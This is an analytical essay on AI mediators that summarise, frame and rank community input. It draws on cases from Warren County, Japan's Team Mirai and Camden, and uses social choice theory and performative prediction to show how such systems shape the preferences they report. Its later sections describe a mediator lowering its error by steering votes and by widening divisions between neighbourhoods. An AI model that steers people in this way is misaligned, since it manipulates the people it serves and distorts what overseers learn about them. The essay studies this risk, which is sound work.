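# AI mediators that shape the community preferences they are meant to track

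## What an AI mediator does for a community

Local governments, political parties and online communities have begun to use AI systems to help large numbers of people make decisions together. These systems, called AI mediators, summarize what people have written, draft proposals and choose which contributions other people see. They are meant to track what the community wants, but people read their output before making up their minds, so they can also influence what people want.

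A town of 1,000 adults might use an AI mediator to help decide whether to close its main street to cars. Each resident writes a few sentences about the idea, and a language model condenses them into a one-page summary. Residents read the summary and vote. The model's developer then uses the votes to train the next version, which writes the summary for the town's next question, perhaps where the displaced parking should go.

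The model has no influence on residents' opinions at the start of this loop, but it influences the votes once residents read its summary before voting. Suppose 520 people would have voted for closure without a summary, and 560 vote for it after reading one. The developer sees only the 560 votes and can't tell that the summary added 40 of them. The second version of the model then learns what the town wants from votes that the first version influenced. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that using a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

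### Summarising, framing and ranking

A mediator summarises when it replaces many contributions with a shorter text. It frames when it supplies the wording of a question or proposal that people see. It ranks when it determines the order in which people see options or comments, and which ones they never see. Most systems do more than one of these.

Each operation could shift the vote on the main street without including anything false. A summary could give two paragraphs to the 400 residents who mentioned cleaner air and half a sentence to the 30 who cannot walk from the nearest bus stop. A framing could call the plan "a six-month trial" when "a closure, with a review after six months" would be just as accurate. A ranking could put one shopkeeper's account of missed deliveries at the top of every undecided resident's screen.

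An AI mediator can shape a community's preferences without anyone intending it to. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A tool built for overall accuracy may fold those 200 into a heading like "community impact", or drop them. On a forum about a homeless shelter, a system that ranks by engagement may place an angry rant above a careful comment on the trade-offs. These examples are illustrations, not measured results, but accuracy and engagement are ordinary design goals. No design is neutral, because a one-page summary of 1,000 opinions must leave out nearly everything, a ballot must be worded somehow, and a list must put something first.

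### The machinery

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. If someone gives it the town's comments twice, it will usually write two different summaries, both fluent and quite possibly both accurate, so there has to be some way to choose between them.

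That is often the work of a reward model, a second program that takes a text and returns a number for how much people would like it. To build one, developers show raters pairs of texts and record which of the two each rater prefers. They then adjust the program until its scores reproduce the choices, commonly under this rule:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two texts. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to prefer either text. If A scores one point higher, the chance that the rater prefers A is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Developers can use the finished reward model to pick the best of several drafts, or to train the language model until it tends to write high-scoring ones. Some mediators estimate a separate score for each participant from what that person wrote. One example is the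 Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind research system that drafts group statements.

A reward model learns what raters liked, and people can like a summary that leaves out their own point. The model also picks up whatever influenced the raters' preferences beforehand. If they had been reading the same mediator's summaries for a year, the scores reflect the influence of those summaries.

Individual scores or rankings still have to become one result, and for that a mediator needs an aggregation rule, which is a voting method under another name. The choice of rule matters a good deal. Let nine residents rank three drafts of a proposal:

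| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. If the draft with the fewest first choices drops out and its votes pass to its supporters' next choice, B is eliminated and C gains its two votes, beating A by five to four. If the drafts are compared in pairs, B wins, beating A by five to four and C by six to three. The nine people's preferences are the same each time, but each method produces a different winner.

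"What the town wants" has no definite meaning until someone names a procedure for combining its members' views. From here on, a communal preference is what a community counts as wanting under a stated procedure of this kind, such as a vote, a ranking rule or an agreed statement.

In AI, "alignment" means getting a system to act in line with what people intend or value. A mediator's alignment target is the set of preferences or values against which people judge its behaviour. In the town, the target could be the opinions that residents wrote at the start, the votes they cast at the end, or the votes they would have cast had they never seen a summary. These can differ once the summary changes anyone's mind. A developer who trains the mediator on the votes residents cast has made those votes the target, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice. Wichers argues more generally in *Democracy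 Needs Friction To Function* that whoever picks what a system optimises has already made a political decision.

### Mediators in use

People seem to want AI in roughly this role. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. When asked how they would like community decisions handled, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them. The participants came from an online recruitment service and two thirds were under 35, so the figures do not represent any country's public. The organisation classes explaining and summarising as "empowerment" because people keep the final decision. They do keep the formal power to decide, but how independent their judgment is depends on how much the explanation influences it.

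The clearest municipal case is in Warren County, Kentucky, whose main city is Bowling Green. The county government, a local consultancy called InnoEngine and Google's technology incubator Jigsaw asked residents what they wanted over the next 25 years. Residents posted ideas and voted on one another's through Polis, an open-source platform from the non-profit Computational Democracy Project. *Computing Consensus* explains that participants in a Polis deliberation submit short statements on a topic the organisers set, and the software sends those statements to other participants. *We Asked. You answered*, the public report on the Warren County exercise, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* counts 3,940 ideas. The average resident therefore voted on about 131 ideas, or some 3% of the total, and the software selected which ones.

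Voting ran from 14 February to 17 March 2025, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Jigsaw's Sensemaker tool, which runs on Google's Gemini model, then grouped the responses by theme, highlighted the most prominent ideas and measured agreement on each. Its report came too late to influence those million votes, but it could influence what followed. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how volunteer groups reviewed the public feedback together before they wrote their recommendations, which became nine priority initiatives. The plan also proposes five-year cycles with further public feedback of the same kind. Residents who take part in a second round will be living with a plan based partly on the first round's AI summary, which will make the county a real case of the hypothetical town in the example.

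In Japan, the operator is a political party. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer who now sits in the upper house of the Diet, the national legislature, founded Team Mirai in 2025. Its AI Interview tool questions people individually about a policy. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, report more than 8,200 interviews by December 2025. On a bill to shrink the Diet, an AI summary condensed over 36,000 messages into thirteen findings, with links back to individual contributions. The interview questions also frame the issue. One of the opening questions was "Do you agree that the Diet should be shrunk?", a wording that survey designers avoid because it invites a yes. People can resist the tool's framing. In one forty-minute session, the respondent declined to discuss the details of seat allocation that the tool raised and insisted instead that the Diet must show it can reform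 itself.

A second Team Mirai tool, Idobata, turns chat conversations into proposed amendments to the party's manifesto. It generated about 98% of the 9,700 suggestions for one version, and the party accepted 190 of them. Anno decides which suggestions to accept. He conceded to Schneier and Sanders that the tools may attract an unrepresentative crowd and may distort what people said, so he uses them to find a range of views rather than to measure how many people hold each one. This guards against treating the output as a vote, but it protects less against distortion, because Anno cannot consider a view that the summary left out.

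By the lower-house election of February 2026, in which Team Mirai won eleven seats, the party's AI policy app had collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, mention with approval that the AI interviewer will challenge a voter's thinking. Perhaps it should, but a voter who is challenged may change position, and the party then hears the new position. The party also runs an app, Gikai, that summarises bills for the public, and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party has agreed to use it. A voter can therefore read an AI summary of a bill and then tell an AI interviewer what should be done about it.

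It is not always obvious who sets the rules for an AI mediator. Wichers reports that the published code of Team Mirai's chatbot included a list of blocked terms, and that the chatbot ran on Claude, a model whose own limits came from its developer, Anthropic. It is unclear whether the party knew about the specific restrictions.

Camden Council in London ran a consultation on adult social care with the think tank Demos from September 2025 to March 2026, and people ended up doing most of the mediating. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) reports that the council threw out one platform's algorithmic predictions of how residents would vote, because the provider had not resolved technical queries, and that staff had to check another platform's AI analysis by hand. Yet the steps were close to the loop. More than 1,200 residents said what mattered to them. Later, more than 550 read a written summary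 of the findings so far and answered a question that began "Based on what you've read".

Between those two rounds, a panel of 41 residents ranked ten themes drawn from the first. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) lists the themes with short descriptions that the council wrote, then quotes the panel's discussions. According to one description, care and support should reflect "personal identity, culture and background". A panellist repeats that sentence word for word and adds, "That sounds really like a good idea to me." Another repeats the line that people should be treated as individuals "with their own history, identity and preferences", and adds "definitely". The panellists were apparently reading the descriptions aloud, and the council then published their words as insight from residents. The descriptions may well have been fair, and the panellists may already have held those views, but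 readers can't tell from the transcript alone whether they did or just liked what they had read.

### Two simpler problems

A mediator can also misreport preferences that have not changed. Weinberg imagines a state consultation on healthcare in which participants split over whether to favour rural clinics or urban hospitals, but the AI summary presents them as broadly agreed on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Someone with enough time could show that the summary is wrong by going back to the responses. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system categorised their input and letting them flag mistakes, which suits this kind of error. In the loop, by contrast, the summary can pass every check against the original comments, because the 40 extra votes for closing the street are sincere and a mediator that reports 560 is correct.

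Preferences also drift for reasons unrelated to the mediator. For example, opinion may swing if a child is hurt on the main street the week before a vote. By the end of the Camden consultation, 83% of the panel felt that their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. But they had spent hours with expert speakers and with one another, and hardly any of them had used the AI question-answering tool, so the AI can account for very little of that change. When preferences would have drifted the same way without the mediator, the developer can keep up by asking people again and retraining on the new answers. But if the mediator helped cause the drift, the same retraining carries its influence into the next version.

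## What it means for a community's preferences to change

In the town's vote on closing its main street, 560 residents were counted in support with the summary, and 520 would have been without it. The 40 extra votes could have several explanations. The most obvious is that 40 residents changed their minds. But 40 residents who still disliked the closure could have ticked "yes" because the summary made that look like the neighbourly answer. Forty supporters who would have stayed at home could have turned out after reading that the result would be close. Or the clerk could have started counting 40 ballots marked "yes, if the bus stop moves" as plain yeses.

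A community's preference can change because members start to want something else, because they want the same thing but report it differently, because different members take part, or because the procedure for combining their views changes. A developer who sees only the combined result can't tell which of these caused the change.

### New beliefs and new values

In economics and AI research, a preference is usually just an ordering of options. For example, a person would rather have the closure than not. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a thin concept because it leaves out why the person prefers one option. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. An ordering can therefore flip because someone believes new facts or weighs the old ones differently.

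Suppose a shopkeeper gives the closure 2 points for every 1% fall in air pollution and takes off 3 points for every minute it adds to a delivery. She expects pollution to fall by 10% and deliveries to take 8 minutes longer, so the closure scores 20 − 24 = −4 and she opposes it. Then she reads the summary. If it persuades her that pollution will fall by 15%, the score becomes 30 − 24 = 6. If her forecast stays at 10% but the summary makes her care more about clean air, so that each 1% fall is now worth 3 points, the score is also 6. In both cases she votes for the closure and supports it equally strongly.

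Her ballot can't show which of these happened. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, any series of choices fits many different sets of values, some of them absurd. Someone could learn more by asking her whether she would still back the closure if pollution fell by only 10%. She would say no if the summary had changed her forecast, and yes if it had changed her values. The answer matters because an air monitor can test her forecast, but not whether clean air deserves 2 points or 3. If her forecast changed because the summary gave her a false figure, the true one should bring her back to her old position.

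Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build this distinction into a model of how AI systems influence people. They give a person's preferences (θ) and beliefs (b) separate variables, which change together with the state of the world (x):

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

In words, the world, preferences and beliefs at the next step depend, with some randomness, on their current state, the AI's actions (a) and how its designers set up the interaction (m), such as how they present the options. Beliefs and preferences can also influence each other. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from passing wants, through practical goals and identity, to lasting values. For example, a shopkeeper who changes only her forecast has changed a practical goal but not her values.

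Some changes don't fit either description. Suppose the summary mentions that parents won't let their children cross the main street alone, and calls the street "unsafe". One resident had always called it safe because nobody had died there in ten years. She now agrees that it is unsafe and votes to close it. She has changed what she counts as safe. She learned no new fact, since she already knew that parents walked their children across, and she would deny that her values have changed, since she always wanted streets to be safe.

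Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call concepts such as health and beauty thick because they both describe and evaluate, and safety seems to be another. The question that worked on the shopkeeper fails here, because this resident can't usefully say whether she would still want the closure if the street were safe until she and the questioner agree on what "safe" means. Kanwal and Tran's model would have to classify her change as one of belief, preference or both, and none of her answers could determine which.

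### Different answers and different people

People's answers can also change when what they want has not. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way that people's readings of the same word can differ in the human ratings developers use to train language models. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If a mediator replaces "Should the town centre be easier to reach?" with "Should the town centre be more accessible?", some residents will think about wheelchairs instead of parking. The totals could then shift even though nobody wants anything new. Asking everyone the same question twice won't expose the problem, because a person who always reads "accessible" in the same way will answer consistently.

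Ghafouri and colleagues also show how a majority verdict can change when different people take part. In one dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent ones. Dropping the most inconsistent raters, which sounds like ordinary quality control, reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, even though no one had changed a rating.

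A mediator that discards rambling or contradictory comments before summarising the rest could shift a town's apparent opinion in the same way. The organisers might not notice, even if they checked that the remaining commenters matched the town's mix of ages and incomes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency, so discarding these comments might leave that mix unchanged.

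### The same rankings, a different winner

The communal preference can change even if everyone's wants, answers and attendance stay exactly the same. Suppose 100 members rank three plans:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. In the earlier example with nine residents, one draft beat each of the others head to head, even though different voting methods chose different drafts. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied these contests. There is no Condorcet winner here, because the majorities form a cycle and every option loses to another.

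If the members vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the result depends on the order:

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A against C | C |
| B against C | B against A | A |
| C against A | C against B | B |

When everyone votes sincerely, the plan that enters last always wins, so a mediator that sets the order picks the outcome. It can still do so when people vote tactically, as long as it anticipates their votes. Suppose the first vote is between A and B, and A's 40 supporters foresee that A would lose the final to C. They prefer B to C, so they vote for B in the first round, and B wins. If everyone looks ahead like this, the three orders in the table produce B, C and A. A mediator also sets an order when it shows a group two drafts at a time and keeps the more popular one.

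How often majority preferences cycle depends on the kind of decision. Ingham (2013) explains in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* that there is no cycle when the options lie along a line, such as the number of hours a street stays closed, and each person likes options less the further they are from a personal ideal. The middle voter's ideal then beats every other option in a majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. But a real plan for a main street covers hours, parking, bus stops and cost. When options vary in several ways like this, a Condorcet winner almost never exists, and where one does, tiny changes in people's preferences can remove it. This is because residents who care most about the hours can give way on parking to win over residents who care most about parking, so some majority can nearly always find a change it likes.

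McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that with options of this kind, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other, including one that every member likes less than some alternative. Feld, Grofman and Miller reply that it is much easier to move a vote toward the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably produce fairly central outcomes. A mediator that controls the order of votes has some room to choose the result, but a group of moderates is unlikely to end up with an extreme plan.

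*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a real case in which a large flying club had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. A few hundred possible fleets were still in contention, and the researchers were club members with their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that control of the agenda alone can sometimes be enough to control a group's decision, though they couldn't yet say how wide a range of circumstances this covered. Cohen, Levine and Plott designed an experiment to encourage discussion and found that the agenda was still a predominant factor in what the group chose.

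The political scientist William Riker argued from results like these that if voting doesn't reveal a popular will, then telling governments to obey the popular will is an empty demand. The political theorist Gerry Mackie answered that cycles are rare, and cited laboratory groups that settled on a decision instead of repeatedly reversing it. Ingham objects that Mackie has confused preferences with decisions, because a group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if the group never reverses a decision. The 100 members in the example would settle on a winner after two votes.

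Ingham is right about that, but Riker's conclusion is still too strong. Seventy-five of the 100 members prefer B to C. That is a fact about the group, and a mediator can report it along with the other two majorities. The problem arises when the mediator has to pick one winner from them. Ingham notes that any rule covering such cases must have at least one of three defects: it treats members unequally, it sometimes picks an option that everyone thinks is worse than another, or it sometimes abandons an option just after more people have come to prefer it to the replacement. A mediator with the third defect would sometimes respond to a change in preferences by moving in the opposite direction.

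### Preferences that begin with the question

The 100 members had rankings before anyone asked, but people often don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that much of the American electorate had no meaningful beliefs even about issues that political elites had fought over for years. On his account, many people answer survey questions almost at random, and researchers call these answers non-attitudes. On a typical policy question of the period, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews roughly two years apart, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin flips. Ghafouri and colleagues found something similar in AI training data. One rater was shown the same exchange three times, a user typing "Hello" and the AI greeting them back, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

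People can also care about a choice and still have no settled ranking. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes an experiment that he and fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. The first bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the players who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second. Slovic argues that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when naming a price and to the odds when choosing.

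The way people are asked also affects which public policies they appear to prefer. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. If one mediator asks a town to choose a plan and another asks what each plan is worth, they could recommend opposite plans even if both report the answers faithfully.

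Other researchers think attitudes are more stable than this. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen argued that vague questions and answer categories accounted for nearly all the inconsistency that earlier researchers had blamed on voters. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe several later scholars who agreed that people have stable attitudes even though their answers shift.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people gave different answers to the same two-option question within one sitting. Better wording made little difference, which counts against Achen. But Jenke and King also doubt that the preferences are missing, because political campaigns, advertisers and dictators have all found people's preferences very hard to change. They attribute much of the switching to randomness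 in how people make decisions. In one of their experiments, people learned that a candidate had a three in four chance of being the better one for them and the country. They then voted for four offices on that basis, and 45% failed at least once to choose the candidate more likely to be better.

The 23% figure alone can't settle the dispute. If a person asked twice gives their favoured answer with probability p each time, the chance of two different answers is 2p(1 − p). That is 23% when p is about 87%, so everyone could lean fairly firmly one way. But 23% of people would also change their answer if 54% never waver and the other 46% flip a coin each time, which is closer to Converse's picture.

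A low rate of switching wouldn't show that a mediator had no influence either. Jenke and King point out that adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion could change many answers, but would change them in the same direction each time. People who read the same slanted summary before both polls could likewise give very consistent answers.

Both sides are probably right about different questions. A shopkeeper who has argued about the main street for twenty years has a preference that one summary is unlikely to overturn, but hardly anyone has a preference about which of three car parks should take the displaced cars until the mediator asks. Experience can make preferences more consistent, but a town doesn't get the practice this takes before it votes on its car parks. Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher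 price on the other, by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

If a preference didn't exist before the question, it is hard to say what tracking it means. Slovic begins with an old joke about three baseball umpires, in which one calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On the car parks, the mediator resembles the third umpire, so two mediators could each ask a fair question and get opposite majorities without either making a mistake.

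A mediator can still be right or wrong about residents who have no opinion on the car parks, because they do have opinions about how far they will walk and how much they will pay. It can also ask about the car parks in several ways. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn from. If the north car park wins under every fair wording, the town leans towards it. If the winner changes with the wording, the accurate report is that the town hasn't decided. A mediator that reports a preference anyway is helping to create it, much as some political theorists think that representing a group helps to form the group. Its work then can't be judged on accuracy alone.

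### Telling the changes apart in data

To tell the four kinds of change apart, organisers need to link each person's answers from one poll to the next. Suppose a city polls 6,000 residents before a mediator publishes its summary and 6,000 afterwards, and support for a plan rises from 50% to 62%.

The organisers should first recount the second poll under the rules of the first. For example, if the second count included people who said "yes, with conditions", and support without them is 58%, the new rule explains 4 points of the 12-point rise. If there are more than two options, the organisers need full rankings so they can test whether the winner changes under any order of votes.

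Next they should look at the 5,000 people who answered both polls. Suppose support among them rose from 51% to 56%. Under a single counting rule, support rose by 8 points in the whole sample and by 5 among the returning respondents, so a change in who took part explains the other 3.

To separate what people want from what they report, the organisers can ask the returning respondents again in several other fair wordings. If they ask too soon, people may remember their earlier answer, and if they wait, events may intervene or people may drop out. Jenke and King deal with this by repeating a question within the same survey after some distracting ones. In an earlier study that used this design with 9,472 people, nobody mentioned noticing the repeat. If support across the other wordings averages 53%, then 3 of the 5 points depended on how the organisers asked, and 2 points may be a real change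 in what people want. If a person's answer changes with every new wording, they may not have had a preference before being asked, and the organisers should count them as undecided.

The organisers can then give a random half of the returning respondents accurate figures on any facts the summary got wrong. If support in that half falls back, the summary had changed beliefs. If it doesn't, the summary may have changed people's values, or what they count as "safe".

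None of this shows that the mediator caused the 2-point change. To find out, the organisers need to estimate the no-mediator baseline, which is how preferences would have changed if nobody had used the mediator. They can do this by randomly assigning some residents to read a sample of the original comments instead of the summary, much as experiments on AI summaries do. The difference between how much the two groups change estimates the induced shift, the part of the change that the mediator caused. If both groups move by 2 points, the estimated induced shift is zero.

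Counting the people who changed their answers would be a poor substitute. At Jenke and King's average rate, about 1,150 of the 5,000 would switch even without a mediator, and many of those switches would cancel out. The city also needs its thousands of respondents, because in a town of 1,000 adults chance alone could easily produce a 2-point gap. The comparison group stops being useful once its members read the summary or talk to a neighbour who has.

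## Predictions that change what they predict

A comparison group can show how far one summary moved opinion, but not where opinion will end up after the mediator is retrained for years on the votes it has shifted. Economists encountered a form of this problem a century ago.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting, as people then practised it, was impossible. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) describes two of his objections. He thought an economy was too complex to follow the regular patterns that forecasters at Harvard were looking for. He also held that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". For example, if a trusted institute forecasts a high price for wheat, farmers plant more and the price falls. The institute could publish a lower forecast to allow for the extra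 planting, but farmers would react to that one as well. Morgenstern thought this cycle had no end, and compared it to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty trying to outguess each other.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published prediction can be accurate even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which can't affect events because nobody hears them. Simon studied election forecasts, which can win votes for the side that is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or behind (an underdog effect).

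Take a council that polls its town every month on the same plan. Without a mediator, 40% of residents would support it. A mediator now publishes an estimate of support, p, before each poll, and some residents like to be on the winning side. Each percentage point by which the estimate exceeds 50% adds half a point of support, and each point by which it falls short takes half a point away. Support after publication is

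R(p) = 0.40 + 0.5(p − 0.5)

The mediator's estimate of 40% support is correct if it stays private, but publishing it lowers support to 35%, which makes the estimate five points too high.

A published estimate comes true when R(p) = p. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the 1954 proof that such an estimate exists. If the mediator publishes 0%, actual support is 15%, which is above the estimate. If it publishes 100%, actual support is 65%, which is below it. If support responds continuously, meaning that a tiny change in the estimate never makes support jump, then the two must be equal somewhere in between. In this town, they are equal at 30%. The same reasoning covers any continuous response, because support can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

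Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists, so a forecaster who knew how the town would respond could publish 30% in the first month and never be wrong. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they objected when a philosopher read the theorem as showing that the forecaster will catch up with the public after enough corrections.

A correct forecast could exist without the forecaster ever finding it, because it is hard to know how the town would respond. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know, among other things, how much people believe the forecast. If residents believed the mediator half as much, each point would move support by a quarter of a point, and the correct estimate would be 36.7% instead of 30%.

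Others doubt how much the theorem proves. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon's proof depends mainly on an assumption about society, which mathematics can't supply. That seems right, since continuity is a claim about how people behave, and some people don't behave that way. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result refutes the claim that public forecasts must fail, but it doesn't show that they usually succeed.

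Some evidence supports the town's bandwagon effect. One survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, found that people were more likely to vote for a party after learning that it was gaining in the polls, and found no underdog effect. But Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that researchers disagree about how strong both effects are. The town's response of half a point for every point is an illustration, and is probably strong compared with responses to real polls.

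### Retraining on votes the mediator has influenced

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem into machine learning, where developers had normally assumed that the data would be the same whichever model they used. Its central idea is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that people produce once a model with settings θ is in use. For an AI mediator, θ could be the billions of numbers inside a language model, and D(θ) the votes that residents cast after reading its summaries. In the monthly poll, θ is just the published estimate p, and D(p) is a set of votes in which a share R(p) are in favour.

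The framework also needs a measure of error, or loss. Count each vote as 1 if it is a yes and 0 if it is a no, and let the loss be the squared difference between the vote and the estimate. An estimate of 0.3 then has a loss of 0.49 on a yes vote and 0.09 on a no vote. A model's risk is its average loss on a given set of data. Its performative risk, PR, is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

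PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data it produces any better. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models. In symbols:

θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ (stable)

θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ (optimal)

The first comparison tests all the other models on the data from one model, while the second tests each model on the data it would produce.

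When data change, developers usually retrain their models on the latest data. In the town, retraining amounts to honest reporting. Each month the mediator publishes the previous poll's result, starting from the 40% that residents supported before it arrived.

| Poll | Published estimate | Support afterwards | Average squared error on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 0.230 |
| 2 | 35% | 32.5% | 0.220 |
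| 3 | 32.5% | 31.25% | 0.215 |
| Eventually | 30% | 30% | 0.210 |

The estimates settle at 30%, the performatively stable point. From then on, the mediator predicts the town's total support exactly each month, but that support is ten points lower than it would have been without a mediator. Nobody has lied or tried to manipulate the result. A developer watching the last column would see the error fall with every update and might conclude that the mediator was getting better at tracking the town's preferences.

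Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. With yes-or-no votes, the distance between two sets of data is the share of voters who would have to switch to turn one into the other. Raising the published estimate by 10 points makes 5% of voters switch, so ε is 0.5.

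The other two symbols describe the loss. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward as the model moves away from the best fit, and for squared error it is 2. β is an upper bound on how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. When a vote switches from no to yes, the slope changes by 2, so β is also 2. The condition therefore becomes ε < 1, so a one-point change in the estimate must move support by less than one point.

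Under this condition, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the town example, this factor is 0.5, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. The proof also requires the loss to curve upward everywhere as a function of the model's settings, which a large language model's loss doesn't do. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that a real mediator will settle, although the town example shows what could happen if one did.

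### Learning and steering

The stable estimate is not the one with the lowest error. To find that one, average the squared error over yes votes and no votes for any published p:

PR(p) = R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = 0.15 + 0.2p

At the stable point of 30%, the risk is 0.21. The risk falls as the estimate falls, reaching its minimum of 0.15 when the mediator announces that nobody supports the plan. That announcement pushes real support down to 15%. The estimate is then 15 points too low, but the residents agree with one another more, so a single number predicts their votes with less error.

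Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of lowering error. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the replacement's error on the data people produce now, and reducing it is learning. The bracket is the change in error that comes from moving people to new data, and making it negative is steering. Suppose the mediator now publishes 30% and its developer considers announcing zero. On today's votes, the risk would rise from 0.21 to 0.30, so as a description of the town the new estimate is much worse. But announcing it would move the votes, which takes 0.15 off the risk and leaves a total of 0.15. (Researchers call a firm's capacity to move people in this way its performative power.)

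The pressure toward steering could act in small steps, even though no sensible council would let a mediator announce that a plan had no support. Suppose a developer tries two versions in two similar towns, one publishing 30% and the other 25%, and keeps whichever has the lower risk after the vote. The first is exactly right about its town's total and has a risk of 0.21. The second pushes support down to 27.5%, misses the total by 2.5 points and has a risk of 0.20, so the developer keeps it. Ordinary retraining wouldn't have led to the second version, because it only looks for the model that best fits the votes already cast. A mediator's tendency to steer therefore depends partly on how its developer chooses between versions.

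It also depends on what counts as an error. If the developer had scored the mediator on the town's total instead of on individual votes, announcing 30% would have produced no error, and announcing zero would have been a mistake. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that stability and optimality differ because machine learning, unlike the 1954 theorem, doesn't assume that perfect prediction is possible. A single published number can match a town's total but not a thousand individual votes, unless they are all the same.

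A mediator can also make people easier to predict by dividing them. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics applies to a town with two neighbourhoods of equal size. Without a mediator, the plan has 70% support in one and 30% in the other. The mediator publishes an estimate of support in each, and residents respond to their own neighbourhood's figure half as strongly as in the first town.

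| | Published estimates | Actual support | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published estimate | None | 70% and 30% | Not applicable |
| Stable | 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.170 |

Honest retraining widens the gap between the neighbourhoods from 40 points to about 53. The mediator with the lowest error exaggerates the division and widens the gap to 60. Support across the whole town is 50% in every row, so anyone who looked only at the total would miss these effects.

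When people respond weakly, there is less to gain from steering. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is well behaved and the data change smoothly with the model. If a one-point change in the estimate moved the first town's support by only a tenth of a point, the stable estimate would be 38.9% and the optimal one 37.5%.

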